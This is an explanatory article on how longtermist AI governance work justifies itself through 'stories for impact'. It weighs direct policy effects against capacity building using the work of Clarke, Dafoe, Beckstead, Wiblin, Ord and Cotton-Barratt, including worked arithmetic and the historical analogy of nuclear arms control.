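# Stories for impact in longtermist AI governance: direct policy effects, capacity building, and how they are weighed

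## What is a story for impact?

A story for impact is a short causal account of how a piece of work could improve the outcome of the transition to advanced AI. People who work on AI governance for the sake of the long-term future use these stories to justify research projects, policy campaigns and fellowship programmes. A story usually includes a direct pathway, in which the content of the work (an answer, a plan, a policy) improves an important decision. It usually also includes an indirect pathway, in which the work leaves behind people, expertise, credibility and connections that improve later decisions, whether or not the content is used.

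Luke Muehlhauser led AI governance grants at the foundation Open Philanthropy. His *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) defines AI governance as the local and global norms, laws, policies, processes, politics and institutions that will affect how the development and deployment of AI turn out for society. The institutions include companies as well as governments, so a company's rule about who may use its models also counts.

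Longtermism is the view that effects on the very long-term future should weigh heavily in what people do now, since most of the people who will ever live may live then. Longtermist AI governance is AI governance work motivated by that concern. AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that studies automated decision-making, criticised longtermism in a 2025 position paper. It found the view weak when applied to the social and political effects of AI and thought that it attracts outsized resources, though it agreed that long-term risks from AI deserve attention.

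Allan Dafoe's essay *AI Governance* (2020) follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining existential risks as risks of human extinction or of some other destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A permanent global tyranny would qualify even if everyone survived it.

Muehlhauser uses "transformative AI" to mean software that affects the world's course at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. His definition applies however general or clever the software is. His example was a handful of narrow systems that automate parts of nuclear command in the United States and Russia and cause an unintended large-scale war, a scenario he hoped was very unlikely. Maas (2023) collected other definitions in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, including software that speeds up world economic growth tenfold, and AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence.

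### Clarke's map of the work

The phrase "stories for impact" is a repeated subheading in *The longtermist AI governance landscape* (Clarke, 2022), an overview for newcomers of what people in the field were doing. Sam Clarke posted it on 17 January 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. He guessed that around 60 people were then working in AI governance out of concern for its very long-term effects. He called the overview his own synthesis and credited earlier forum posts by Dafoe, Muehlhauser and the research group Convergence Analysis.

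Clarke arranged most of the work along a spectrum from foundational to applied. Strategy research is at the foundational end, and its aim is to identify high-level goals that would clearly raise the odds of a good outcome if achieved. One example is forecasting when transformative AI will arrive. If it is coming soon, slowly growing a large field of experts looks less promising, and if it is very far off, the whole field should probably rank lower among the world's problems. Clarke also counted the fairly narrow question of how much computing power the human brain uses as strategy research, because the answer bears on the forecast.

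Tactics research looks for a plan that would help achieve a given goal. Clarke's examples include the Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI companies to promise in advance to share extremely large profits. It serves two goals, weakening the incentive to race and reducing inequality.

Policy development turns a plan into a recommendation that an official could act on, by settling exactly what to ask for and how to word it. A white paper on how governments could monitor AI development is one example. Advocacy means deciding who should make the request, to whom and when, and then making it. For example, the *Future Proof* report from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, called for a commitment to keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications. Civil servants handle implementation, or company staff do if the policy is corporate. Clarke's corporate example was the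 Partnership on AI's set of recommendations for publishing AI research responsibly, which a laboratory would implement by applying them to its own papers. He grouped development, advocacy and implementation together partly because details matter in all of them; a subtle loophole, for instance, can make a regulation useless.

Field-building is outside the spectrum. Clarke used the term only for work whose sole and explicit aim is to bring people into the field or make it more effective, such as Open Philanthropy's Technology Policy Fellowship. A research project that happens to train its authors does not count.

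He also warned against treating the spectrum as a one-way flow from theory to practice. Advocates learn what officials will accept, and researchers who ignore that knowledge may produce plans that no government would adopt.

A funder can have a story for impact about work whose author would describe its purpose quite differently. One reader of the post pointed out that many of the people at the organisations on Clarke's lists did not share the longtermist motive, and Clarke agreed. Open Philanthropy funded projects that it expected to improve the outcome of transformative AI, whether or not the grantee was interested in the subject.

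The table gives the stories that Clarke attached to each kind of work on the spectrum.

| Kind of work | Direct story | Indirect story |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy research | The field has many possible goals and little clarity about which matter; the research helps people to choose the most important ones. | A clear account of the aim attracts people to the field. It also gives advocates something definite to say when they later ask for costly or dramatic action. |
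| Tactics research | People use the solutions to make better decisions, in policy and in later research. | Even if some solutions go unused, the work enlarges the field and improves researchers' insight, expertise, connections and credibility. |
| Policy development, advocacy and implementation | Good policies raise the chance of a successful transition to a world with advanced AI. | Even if nobody can be sure that a policy idea is good, work on it builds insight, expertise, connections and credibility before the most important decisions arrive. |

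Clarke took the two stories for tactics research from Dafoe, who calls the direct view the product model of research and the indirect view the field-building model. The concern about timing in the bottom row comes from Muehlhauser, who used "crunch time" for a period of perhaps one to twenty years in which people might make the decisions that most affect how transformative AI turns out. Clarke wanted the field to start learning how policy gets made before such a period begins.

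The indirect stories share a column, but they differ in whether they depend on the work succeeding. Clarke wrote each one for tactics research and policy work with an "even if", meaning that the benefit is supposed to remain when the content fails. His indirect stories for strategy research have no "even if". A clear account of the field's purpose can attract recruits only if the research produces one, so a strategy project that ends in confusion loses the direct benefit and most of the indirect benefit. The researchers would still have learned something, but Clarke did not list that among the stories for strategy research.

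He also did not treat the indirect story as a reason to push for policies regardless of their effects, just to gain practice. He said people should be very careful about implementing policies that could turn out to be harmful, for instance by constraining later policy.

Field-building produces only capacity, with no separate content whose effects could be traced, so it has no direct and indirect story. Clarke instead gave it a "growth model" and a "metropolis model". Under the growth model, the aim is a field with many people who share its concerns and have the expertise to do important research and policy work. Clarke thought this might be most valuable once a lack of strategic clarity (Muehlhauser's term for knowing which goals are worth pursuing) was less of an obstacle to such work. The metropolis model borrows a metaphor from Dafoe, who wanted the field to be a hub with dense connections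 to computer science, social science and policymaking, rather than an isolated island. Under this model, the value lies in access to expertise outside the field. A programme can do well on one model and badly on the other. For example, a fellowship that recruits only convinced longtermists adds people but may add few connections.

Clarke said the field could be mapped in other ways. Maas (2023), in *Advanced AI Governance*, later divided the literature into work that clarifies the problem, work that identifies options, and work that prescribes policy. Clarke would class much of the first group as strategy research. But Maas was sorting publications by the question they address, and his scheme has no separate category for field-building, which often produces no publication.

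### How it differs from a theory of change, an intermediate goal and a theory of victory

"Story for impact" refers to a customary way of arguing that no one has formally defined. Clarke used the phrase as a heading without defining it, and promised only to "sketch" some stories. Dafoe's subtitle uses the phrase "theory of impact". Maas included an "impact story" alongside a theory of victory in his definition of a strategic approach, where it describes what solving the entire problem would look like, which is much broader than the case for one project. Three related terms have clearer meanings, but writers in the field sometimes use them interchangeably.

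A theory of change is an older and stricter tool, which charities and aid agencies use to plan and evaluate their programmes. It sets out the cause-and-effect steps from an organisation's activities to the final benefit. Effective Thesis' *Theory of Change for High Impact Research* recommends one for any research project, to counter the common assumption that impact will simply follow once the research is complete. According to the checklist in *Theory of change*, a note for reviewers, a good one states the evidence and assumptions behind every step, how confident its writers are in each, and who has to act. Common mistakes include stopping before the final benefit (for example, at more immunisations when the aim is better health) and packing several outcomes into one step, as when a government "introduces and enforces regulation". Writers should also revise the theory regularly and tie it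 to a plan for measurement.

By that standard, Clarke's direct story for policy work would fail. It begins with good policies already in place and ends with better odds for humanity. It leaves out who adopts the policies, who enforces them, and why they would bind the developers that matter. These gaps are not a serious fault in an introductory overview, but they show how much can be missing from what is still considered a story for impact.

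An intermediate goal is an aim with no causal account attached. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2023) defines it as a goal for reducing extreme AI risk that is more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" and less specific than a particular intervention. Rethink Priorities compares such goals to global health goals like developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines or improving literacy in sub-Saharan Africa. It listed 53 candidates for AI governance and asked people with knowledge of the field how they would feel about funding for each.

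Choosing among such goals would be hard even if all of them were achievable. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, but Muehlhauser observed that it might also increase the risk by favouring AI development in states with lower safety standards. A story for impact can describe convincingly how a project would bring about tighter regulation without addressing whether that regulation would reduce risk.

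A theory of victory covers the whole problem. In its survey, Rethink Priorities used the term for the main high-level plan by which humanity could plausibly manage transformative AI and reach long-lasting good outcomes. In a later essay, Convergence Analysis traced the idea to warfare and split it into an endgame, the secure state one hopes to reach, and a strategy for reaching it. The endgame has to reduce existential risk from AI to a negligible level and keep it there for a very long time, without locking humanity into a bad or mediocre future. The strategy has to be plausible and give people a course of action, which rules out hoping for luck. The theory should also work across different scenarios, so it may consist of conditional plans, with one for fast AI progress and another for slow.

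Convergence Analysis discussed three candidates without choosing between them. One is an international moratorium on AI development beyond some threshold. Another is an "AI Leviathan", a single well-controlled AI system or AI-enhanced agency that could enforce security on everyone else. The third is defensive acceleration, an effort to keep defensive uses of AI permanently ahead of offensive ones.

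*Mechanisms for Supporting Verifiable Claims*, one of Clarke's examples of tactics research, shows how the four terms apply to a project. It proposed practices that would let AI developers make claims about their own conduct that outsiders could check. The theory of change in the table is an illustration of the form, and its steps follow from Clarke's short description of the project's aims.

| Term | What it looks like for the verification project |
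|---|---|
| Story for impact | Direct: developers adopt the practices, oversight improves, and the pressure to cut corners on safety eases. Indirect: even if no developer adopts them, the researchers gain expertise and contacts that help with later decisions. |
| Theory of change | (1) Researchers publish the practices. (2) Managers at a leading developer adopt them, on the assumption that the cost is bearable. (3) Outside auditors check the developer's claims. (4) Rival developers trust the auditors' findings. (5) The rivals feel less need to hurry and spend more effort on safety. (6) The risk of a catastrophe falls. For each step the authors give their evidence and their confidence. |
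| Intermediate goal | Reduce the competitive pressure on AI developers to cut corners on safety. |
| Theory of victory | States agree on a moratorium on AI beyond a certain threshold and keep to it, partly because each can check what the others are doing. |

Spelling out the steps reveals a doubt that the story leaves out. A rival might trust the auditors completely, conclude that the leading developer is being careful and therefore slow, and speed up. The Windfall Clause serves nearly the same intermediate goal in a different way, so a funder who cares about racing could compare the two projects, but their separate stories do little to help with that comparison.

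The project's value depends most on the theory of victory. Convergence Analysis thought that a moratorium would need unprecedented global coordination, and Dafoe suggested that technical advances in verification could make such coordination easier. The project is therefore close to essential for someone who hopes for a moratorium. It would seem to matter much less if a first mover built an AI Leviathan alone and imposed security on everyone else, since that plan would not require rivals to trust one another. Clarke mentioned theories of victory only at the end of his overview, as another way of dividing up the field, and he did not say which theory any of his stories for impact relies on.

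## How do writers separate direct from indirect effects?

Clarke borrowed the two models of research from an essay that Dafoe published in September 2020 on the website of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Dafoe was the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI and later became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. In the essay, he asked what research on a topic should look like if the researchers want to have the best possible effect on the world.

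### The asset-decision model

Dafoe reasoned that somebody will eventually make a decision that matters for how advanced AI turns out. He thought this person could be an AI researcher, an activist, a public intellectual, a chief executive, a general, a diplomat or a head of state. People doing research today are unlikely to make that decision themselves, and they may not know who will. But they can produce assets, meaning anything that would later help the decision-maker choose well. Dafoe called this a two-stage asset-decision model.

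The assets he listed were technical solutions, strategic insights, a shared perception of the risks, a more cooperative worldview, well-motivated and competent advisers, and credibility, authority and connections for those advisers. Suppose two governments are negotiating limits on military AI. A technical solution might be a way for each side to check whether the other is complying. A shared perception of the risks would mean that both delegations already believe an arms race would endanger their own country. A competent adviser can tell a minister which of the other side's offers would work, and the minister is more likely to listen if the adviser has a good reputation.

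People disagree about which of these assets are worth paying for. Under the product model, research is valuable mainly because it answers specific important questions. Dafoe thought this suited applied research with a well-defined problem, such as the search for a COVID-19 vaccine, where funders knew in advance what they wanted and most of the value lay in a usable vaccine. He suggested that the product model is popular because researchers have a reason to tell a concrete story about their findings when they seek grants, and because their careers depend heavily on what they publish.

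Under the field-building model, most of the value comes from what the research does to the field. Dafoe named five benefits of this kind:

- Experts from other disciplines start to work on AI governance.
- The researchers become more competent as a byproduct of doing the research.
- People with thoughtful views on long-term risks gain intellectual authority and prestige.
- The field grows, with wider networks, better career paths and more room for junior people.
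- Senior people can screen and train junior researchers, give them credentials and place them in jobs.

Two of the assets on his longer list, a shared perception of the risks and a cooperative worldview, don't fit neatly into either model. Officials, executives and voters would have to hold these views, and most of them will never join the field. A persuasive paper might spread both views through its argument. That looks like an effect of the product, but it doesn't require anyone to apply a specific answer from the paper.

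### The 80% estimate

Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from assets other than the research product. He thought the product accounts for more of the value in technical AI safety research, but still less than half. He gave no derivation for either estimate. As the founding director of a research centre, he could observe these other assets closely, but he also had a reason to think well of them.

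He didn't explain why the two fields differ. A plausible reason is that a safety technique that works can go straight into an AI system, while a governance proposal needs a government or company willing to adopt it.

The share of a project's value that comes from its findings can affect which project a funder chooses. Suppose an ordinary governance project is worth 100 units, with 20 from its findings and 80 from other benefits. One applicant would produce findings twice as valuable, with the same other benefits, totaling 40 + 80 = 120. Another would produce ordinary findings but twice the other benefits, totaling 20 + 160 = 180. If findings made up half the value of an ordinary project, the two applicants would tie at 150. The funder's choice therefore depends on whether the findings' share is above or below one half, and Dafoe put it below one half in both fields.

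This arithmetic counts the findings and the side benefits separately, which is doubtful. Much of a researcher's authority comes from good findings, so a project with worthless findings would probably lose a large part of the other 80 units too. Dafoe thought most people should still concentrate on producing good research, even if the main purpose is to build the field. He compared this to government funding of basic science. Agencies award grants and fellowships mainly on the merits of the research, but the political case for the spending usually rests on its byproducts for the country, such as expertise, talent networks, spin-off businesses and the capacity to absorb cutting-edge science.

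The 80% estimate describes the field's research as a whole, and a particular paper could be very different. For example, if an official needs to know by Friday whether a proposed rule has a loophole, nearly all the value of the memo is in the answer. The estimate also doesn't justify careless research, or choosing projects only by how many people they train.

Dafoe allowed in a footnote that the product model becomes more appropriate as particular governance problems come into focus, become urgent and need a written solution. The extreme case would be drafting the constitution of an important new institution, where the text itself is the product. Even then, he expected the drafters' tacit knowledge (what they know but can't easily write down) to play a critical role. By this reasoning, the 80% figure should fall as problems become more concrete, so the 2020 estimate is a poor guide to work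 on a bill that legislators are already debating.

### Plans, planning and the bomb

Dafoe defended the field-building model mainly with the example of international AI control. He could imagine intense competition over AI, particularly military AI, putting the whole world at risk and leading governments to look for a way to restrain it. But he predicted that any attempt to write the plan many years in advance was almost guaranteed to fail. Planners would have to guess how strong governments will be, what kind of danger AI will pose and how people will perceive it, where in the research process anyone could exert control, and how the major powers will relate to each other.

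But trying to write the plan could still be worthwhile, because the planners learn from the attempt. Dafoe quoted Eisenhower's maxim, "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable", and offered himself as an example. He believed he had learned a great deal about international control through research, reading and conversation. He found it hard to distil the lessons into writing, but thought he could apply the most important ones if a particular situation arose.

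His historical evidence was the attempt to control nuclear weapons. In 1913 the novelist H.G. Wells imagined atomic bombs and sketched their political consequences. This helped others, including the physicist Leo Szilard, to see early on that the world would need some form of global control to avoid a catastrophic arms race. When governments tried to establish it in 1945 and 1946, the result depended on details that Wells could not have planned for. These included American and Soviet bargaining over Eastern Europe, espionage, the technical facts of building and controlling the weapons, the workings of the new United Nations, public opinion, and the personalities of a few men.

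Dafoe argued that the most serious plan for international control of nuclear energy, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, would not have existed without the technical brilliance of people like Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, nearly scuttled it, and Bernard Baruch distorted it and then argued for it poorly. The United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations in 1946, which Los Alamos National Laboratory describes as the first formal American proposal for such control. The plan failed to win enough support, and an arms race followed.

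Dafoe concluded that to intervene in such a moment, a field needs experts on a wide range of global issues. These experts have to be ready to adapt their knowledge to the diplomatic problem at hand, and people with power have to trust them enough to include them in the discussions.

The episode is strong evidence that a detailed plan from 1913 would have been useless by 1945, and that individual experts made a difference. It supports the rest of the argument less well, because Wells's contribution was itself written and his general warning remained useful for decades. This suggests that a broad diagnosis, which researchers can also publish, can last much longer than a detailed plan.

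Bush and Oppenheimer also gained their expertise by running wartime science, not by training in an earlier field of nuclear governance. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, wrote that scientists, policymakers and other specialists began exploring policy options for nuclear technology in 1944, only about two years before the Baruch Plan. The case therefore shows that a government needs capable people at the decisive moment, but not that anyone has to start building a field decades ahead. It also doesn't show whether later generations of arms-control experts changed what governments did.

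Groves is a difficult case for the field-building model. Dafoe noted that he did much to persuade American decision-makers, wrongly, that the United States would keep its nuclear monopoly for a long time. He could do this because he controlled the information about the weapons and the world's nuclear supplies. Groves had authority, connections and access to the people in power, and he used them to make the decision worse. Dafoe's list does specify "well-motivated and competent" advisers, so he wasn't claiming that influence is good whoever has it. But a funder who counts how many alumni work in government measures their access and doesn't directly measure whether their advice is good.

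### How wide the capacity should be

Someone who accepts the field-building model still has to decide what kind of field to build. Dafoe thought this depends on what kind of problem AI turns out to be, and he described three perspectives on that.

From the superintelligence perspective, the danger comes from an AI agent far more capable than humans. Someone who takes this view would concentrate on AI safety and on the few groups most likely to build such an agent. From the ecology perspective, the future contains many kinds of AI systems, some like agents and others more like services or corporations. From the general-purpose technology perspective, AI resembles steam power or electricity, and it could change military, economic and political life without any single system being especially powerful. For example, AI that analyses satellite images and undersea sensor data might make one country's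 nuclear forces more vulnerable to a first strike. A researcher has to know about nuclear deterrence as well as AI to understand that risk.

The ecology and general-purpose technology perspectives spread the risk over more scenarios and give existing institutions a larger part in the outcome. Dafoe saw value in all three perspectives, so he wanted a diverse portfolio of work. This was the reasoning behind his metropolis metaphor. He admitted that such variety makes setting priorities harder. When every topic gets some weight, someone has to decide how much each deserves. The metaphor supports variety, but a funder can't use it to decide whether the next grant should go to an economist or to a specialist in satellites.

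### Broad and targeted attempts

Philosophers concerned with the long-term future had been drawing a similar distinction for some years. Beckstead's (2013) doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, placed attempts to influence the distant future on a spectrum from very broad to very targeted. Broad attempts rely on unforeseeable benefits from ripple effects, which are consequences that spread from person to person long after an action. Targeted attempts aim at more specific effects, or at a fairly narrow class of ripple effects. He gave better education for talented young people as an example of a broad attempt and preventing an asteroid from hitting Earth as an example of a targeted one. He placed teaching children to be good stewards of the future somewhere in between.

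Beckstead argued for taking broad approaches seriously because history can change lastingly for better or worse without a catastrophe, and there are too many possible changes for anyone to plan for each. When the risk is human extinction, by contrast, it makes sense to ask which specific threats are largest and how to reduce them. He gave the example of the US Constitution. Its framers could have produced a different document, and the one they wrote has affected government policy ever since. An observer could have seen that the decision was important but would have struggled to specify in advance what to do about it. Beckstead thought the promising ways to influence such changes may be highly indirect, such as improving education, science or the political system.

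He wrote that nobody knew how much the ripple effects of ordinary actions shape the distant future, or where on the spectrum the best opportunities lie. He did not conclude that broad attempts are better overall.

In a later argument, reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum wiki's entry *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, Beckstead imagined someone in the year 1500 who reads a novel featuring a telephone and wants people in the future to have good long-distance communication. Beckstead argued that designing telephones would be pointless, and that this reader would do better to become a teacher or resist political and religious threats to science, and leave the telephone to people who know how to build one. Dafoe's argument about nuclear control has the same structure, but the gap is decades rather than centuries. Toby Ord has objected that the comparison with 1500 may mislead, because most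 existential risk now comes from technologies developed since the middle of the twentieth century.

80,000 Hours' *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* (2017) drew the distinction slightly differently, as a choice between targeted changes that would be very important in a narrow range of scenarios and general changes that would be useful in a broad range. This version separates changes by how many possible futures would contain the benefit, while the dissertation separated them by whether anyone can foresee it.

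Clarke used almost the same words for policies. His example of a targeted policy was the commitment to keep AI out of nuclear command. General policies create capacity to deal with a broad class of problems, and his example was government monitoring of AI development. He thought policy work should mostly focus on general ideas, because AI's development is so uncertain, while still pushing for specific ideas that are obviously good.

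The nuclear commitment is targeted in the sense of Beckstead's dissertation, because its intended benefit is specific and easy to foresee. But by the 2017 standard it has some claim to be general, because it could be valuable whether AI becomes superintelligent or remains fairly ordinary. Clarke's general policies complicate the idea that capacity is what remains when a policy fails. If a government sets up a monitoring office, the state gains capacity only because the policy succeeded.

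### Four criteria inside one distinction

When people call an effect "direct", they may mean that it takes few causal steps, that it comes soon, that it depends on the content of the work being right, or that it changes a decision by the person the work was written for. Effects often meet all four criteria, as when a good memo persuades its reader to close a loophole next month. But effects meet only some of them often enough to cause confusion.

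#### The number of causal steps

Counting steps is the most intuitive way to separate direct from indirect effects, but the least reliable. Robert Wiblin complained about a related confusion in *What is a 'broad intervention' and what is a 'narrow intervention'?* (2015). He found six different distinctions behind the words "broad" and "narrow": whether a path to impact is long or short, whether there are many paths or few, whether the plan works in many possible futures or only one, whether it has many weak steps or few, whether the weakest steps come early or late, and whether it starts with few routes and opens out into many or starts with many and narrows to a few.

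In *Comment on 'What is a 'broad intervention''*, a reply to Wiblin's post, Cotton-Barratt (2015) proposed using "direct" and "indirect" for short and long causal paths, and "narrow" and "broad" for few and many paths. In an example from the forum's wiki, handing out bed nets to prevent malaria is both direct and narrow. A charity distributes the nets, families install them, and the nets protect people from mosquitoes. Promoting peace is both indirect and broad, because it could reduce existential risk in many ways, each requiring a long sequence of events.

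Cotton-Barratt was particularly suspicious of plans that are indirect and narrow, because one mistake anywhere in a single long chain can ruin the whole plan. Many policy proposals have this form, including ones that Clarke would count as having direct impact. A legislature has to pass the rule, an agency has to enforce it, companies have to comply, and their compliance has to reduce a real danger. A researcher who learns something while writing the proposal and later passes it on to a minister takes fewer steps, so by that measure the "direct" story is often the more indirect of the two.

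It's also hard to say what counts as a step. A plan with ten steps that each have a 90% chance of success has about a 35% chance overall, but an advocate could describe the same plan as one step with a 35% chance. Wiblin suggested counting only steps that are less than 99% likely, but he accepted that people could still lump events together arbitrarily. Under his rule, a chain of a hundred events that are each 99.5% likely would have no steps, even though the whole chain has only about a 61% chance of working.

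How the steps in a causal chain depend on each other can matter more than how many there are. Wiblin's example was lobbying for a change in education policy, which may have an impact in many ways, but only if the law changes. Suppose that a law has a 30% chance of passing, and that once it passes there are five independent ways for it to do good, each with a 20% chance. If the law passes, there is about a 67% chance that at least one of the five works, but before it passes the chance is only about 20%. An advocate who describes only the five ways makes the plan sound much more likely to work than it is.

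#### The delay

Delay is easier to measure, but it doesn't consistently match the other criteria either. A treaty clause on emergency inspections might do nothing for twenty years and then prevent a war, and its benefit would still depend entirely on its content. Capacity building is usually described as preparation for later decisions, but those decisions can come soon. A junior researcher might meet an official at a workshop on one subject and give useful advice on another the following week.

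#### Whether the content has to be right

Clarke's "even if" clauses rely on the third criterion, whether the benefit needs the content to be right. If a campaign asks a legislature for a new AI law and loses, the proposed law helps nobody, but the advocates have learned how a committee works, which objections companies raise, and whom to call next time. They would have learned many of the same things by winning, so this benefit doesn't depend on the result.

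But an indirect benefit that holds even if the work is never used may not hold if the work is wrong. A sound proposal that nobody adopts may leave its author's reputation intact or even improve it. If the proposal contains an embarrassing error, the author may still learn from it, but officials will be less inclined to ask for the author's advice. If a government adopts a bad proposal, the harm from the policy could outweigh anything the author learned.

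A law that creates a regulator falls between the two pathways by this criterion. It has to be good enough to pass and to produce a working institution, but the legislators who vote for it can be wrong about any particular danger they have in mind. If the law gives the regulator's staff broad enough powers, they can still respond to whatever danger does appear.

Long causal chains with many branches can also hide a harmful step. Wiblin thought that people who describe their plans as broad or robust usually ignore how uncertain it is whether the later steps are good or bad. In his hypothetical example, a plan has many paths to improving humanity's forecasting, but better forecasting turns out to be harmful, so the extra paths only make harm more likely. The same objection applies to capacity building, because making people better able to act helps only if they act well.

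#### Whose decision changes

The fourth criterion is whose decision changes. Policy papers usually address legislators or officials, so it's natural to call an effect on those readers direct. But the asset-decision model also covers decisions by generals, activists and AI researchers. A paper addressed to a parliament might have its largest effect on an engineer who reads it and decides to work on safety. That effect could be quick, take one step and depend entirely on the paper's argument being sound, even though the author never planned it.

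### One paper, five routes

Suppose a researcher publishes a paper proposing that AI developers be required to notify a government office before starting any training run that uses more than a certain amount of computing power. A training run uses a great deal of computing power to produce an AI model from data. The table shows five hypothetical ways the paper might do good.

| Route | Causal steps | Delay | Does the content have to be right? | Whose decision improves? |
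|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Law:** a legislature adopts the rule, and officials intervene in a dangerous run. | Many | Years | Yes. The threshold has to catch the dangerous runs. | Legislators, then officials |
| **Volunteer:** one developer starts to report its runs without a law, and officials use the reports. | Few | Months | Yes, for the same reason. | Managers at the developer, then officials |
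| **Office:** the law passes, and the office's staff later use their skills on a different problem. | Many | Years | Partly. The rule has to pass and the office has to function, but the threshold can be wrong. | Officials facing a problem that the author did not foresee |
| **Critic:** another researcher finds a flaw in the threshold and designs a better rule. | Several | Months or years | No, but it has to be clear enough for someone to find the flaw. | The other researcher, then perhaps legislators |
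| **Adviser:** the author learns how governments work and later advises one on an unrelated rule. | Few | Years | No, though a bad mistake could cost the author the job. | An official whom the author may not have met yet |

Each criterion sorts these routes differently. The volunteer and adviser routes are the shortest, but only one of them needs the paper's content to be right. The author would probably describe the law route to a funder as the paper's direct impact, although it's among the longest and slowest. The critic route depends on the paper's content even though that content is wrong, because the other researcher could not have improved the threshold without a definite proposal to examine.

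The office route is the hardest to classify. It builds capacity, as indirect effects do, and helps with problems that nobody had in mind when the paper came out. But it disappears if the legislature rejects the proposal, so it can't make up for a failed campaign. A funder who lists it as both a direct and an indirect effect will count the same benefit twice.

How a writer classifies the office can also change an estimate like Dafoe's. Suppose someone values the law route at 20 units, the volunteer route at 5, the office at 30, the critic at 10 and the adviser at 35, for a total of 100. If the office counts as capacity, 75% of the paper's value is indirect. If it counts as a result of the paper's content, because the office exists only if the proposal becomes law, the indirect share is 45%. Two funders could therefore agree on every fact about the paper and the value of every route, but still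 disagree about whether most of its value lies outside the research product.

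## When does capacity building beat direct policy work?

Capacity takes time to build, and it is of little use if the important decisions have been made before anyone can use it. Direct policy work can have an effect sooner, but people who do it early have to guess what the problem will look like. To choose between them, a funder has to estimate how much time is left and how much later work an hour spent building capacity today can produce.

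### Ord's argument about timing

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked when each kind of work is most valuable. He wrote about existential risk in general, with AI as his main example.

He argued for waiting because it is hard to see far into the future. He imagined a researcher who spends a decade on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She might later find that AI was not the most serious risk, that she had worked on the wrong part of it, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more than technical research. In any of these cases she would have wasted part of the decade, which she could have avoided by working later, with better information. Policy work has the same weakness, as Dafoe argued about early plans for international AI control.

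Ord also gave four reasons to work early. The first is course setting. If a movement is training specialists in one risk when it needs generalists, the sooner it changes direction, the less effort it wastes. The second is self-improvement, by which he meant lasting gains that need little upkeep, such as a degree, political influence or a better-run organisation. People who make these gains early have more years to use them.

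The third reason is that recruitment can grow much faster than invested money, because recruits also recruit. Money invested at a real return of a few percent a year could buy about twice as much labour after two or three decades. Ord thought an extra hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work. This growth slows once the people most likely to join have joined, and he warned that a movement that grows too fast may change its core values or collapse.

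The last reason is serial depth, which means that some tasks have stages that must be done in order, as a builder has to finish one storey before starting the next. Ord was least certain about this reason, because the examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most. But it matters a good deal for policy, because an agency can't hire and train inspectors until the law has passed. Serial depth is also the only one of the four reasons that favours early direct work, while the others favour capacity building.

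Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He also thought that work on growth or course setting could plausibly produce ten times as much value, but he didn't say what he was comparing it with. If he meant an hour of later research, these figures would make an hour of recruiting in 2014 worth more than a hundred hours of research that year. He didn't derive either number, and he suggested that quantitative models might add something to his account.

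In 2014, Ord advised favouring course setting, self-improvement and growth over the following decade and leaving more of the direct research for later decades. He relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, then 26 years away. His own median for transformative AI is now 2038, 12 years away. The two forecasts define the event differently, but someone who fully accepts the 2014 argument should still want a larger share of direct work today than Ord recommended then.

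### Direct work also recruits and teaches

Ord allowed for some early research, which he valued for its effect on later work. It might show whether a risk is credible, win the respect of academics, or give fundraisers something concrete to talk about.

Some readers of the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay from the Global Priorities Project, a research group, gave direct work a larger role than the essay does. One argued that a movement needs something to form around, and that it takes interesting research to attract people who want to do research, because talk about research attracts people who like to talk about it. The same reader thought that concrete work teaches things that planning would not, and pointed out that a movement might disband, or its members lose interest, before the time comes for direct work.

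Another reader argued that early workers can do a larger share of the total safety research, which matters if AI arrives before most of the expected research has happened. Someone replied that this advantage cancels out because early workers take the easiest tasks and leave harder ones for later workers. That reply works only if later workers arrive in time to do the harder tasks, and they may not if AI comes early.

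Policy campaigns also build capacity, since advocates learn from a campaign even if it fails. So the capacity that a training programme produces should be compared with the capacity that a campaign produces as a byproduct plus the campaign's direct effects.

### What the formal models assume and find

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) modelled the advantage of early workers. He compared safety work for a scenario where human-level AI arrives within 20 years of the time of writing with work for one where it arrives 20 to 70 years after. He thought the early scenario favours direct work, because recruitment could take decades to produce results, and the late scenario favours capacity building.

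He assumed that nobody knows how difficult the safety problem is, even to within several orders of magnitude. If so, the chance of success rises roughly with the logarithm of total effort, so going from 10 researcher-years to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. One more researcher-year then raises the chance of success by an amount proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is the total effort the problem will receive before people need the answer.

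The first model counts only direct effects. It multiplies three ratios, for which Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute:

- The early scenario is 0.22 times as likely as the late one.
- Present work is 1.5 times as relevant to the early scenario, because people can see it more clearly.
- The late scenario will receive 10 times as much work in total, so an extra unit of work on the early one adds 10 times as much.

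Multiplying these median estimates gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on the early scenario is about three times as valuable, even though that scenario is much less likely.

The second model counts only growth. Cotton-Barratt assumed that work on each problem grows exponentially and that anyone who raises the total by 1% today keeps it 1% higher forever. Because success depends on the logarithm of the total, that 1% adds the same chance of success whenever AI arrives. The value of working on a scenario therefore depends on how likely the scenario is and how much work it takes to raise its total by 1%. The researchers' median guess was that the late scenario had already received three times as much work as the early one, so a 1% increase takes three times as much work. The ratio of the value of early-scenario work to late-scenario work is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the late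 scenario about one and a half times as valuable.

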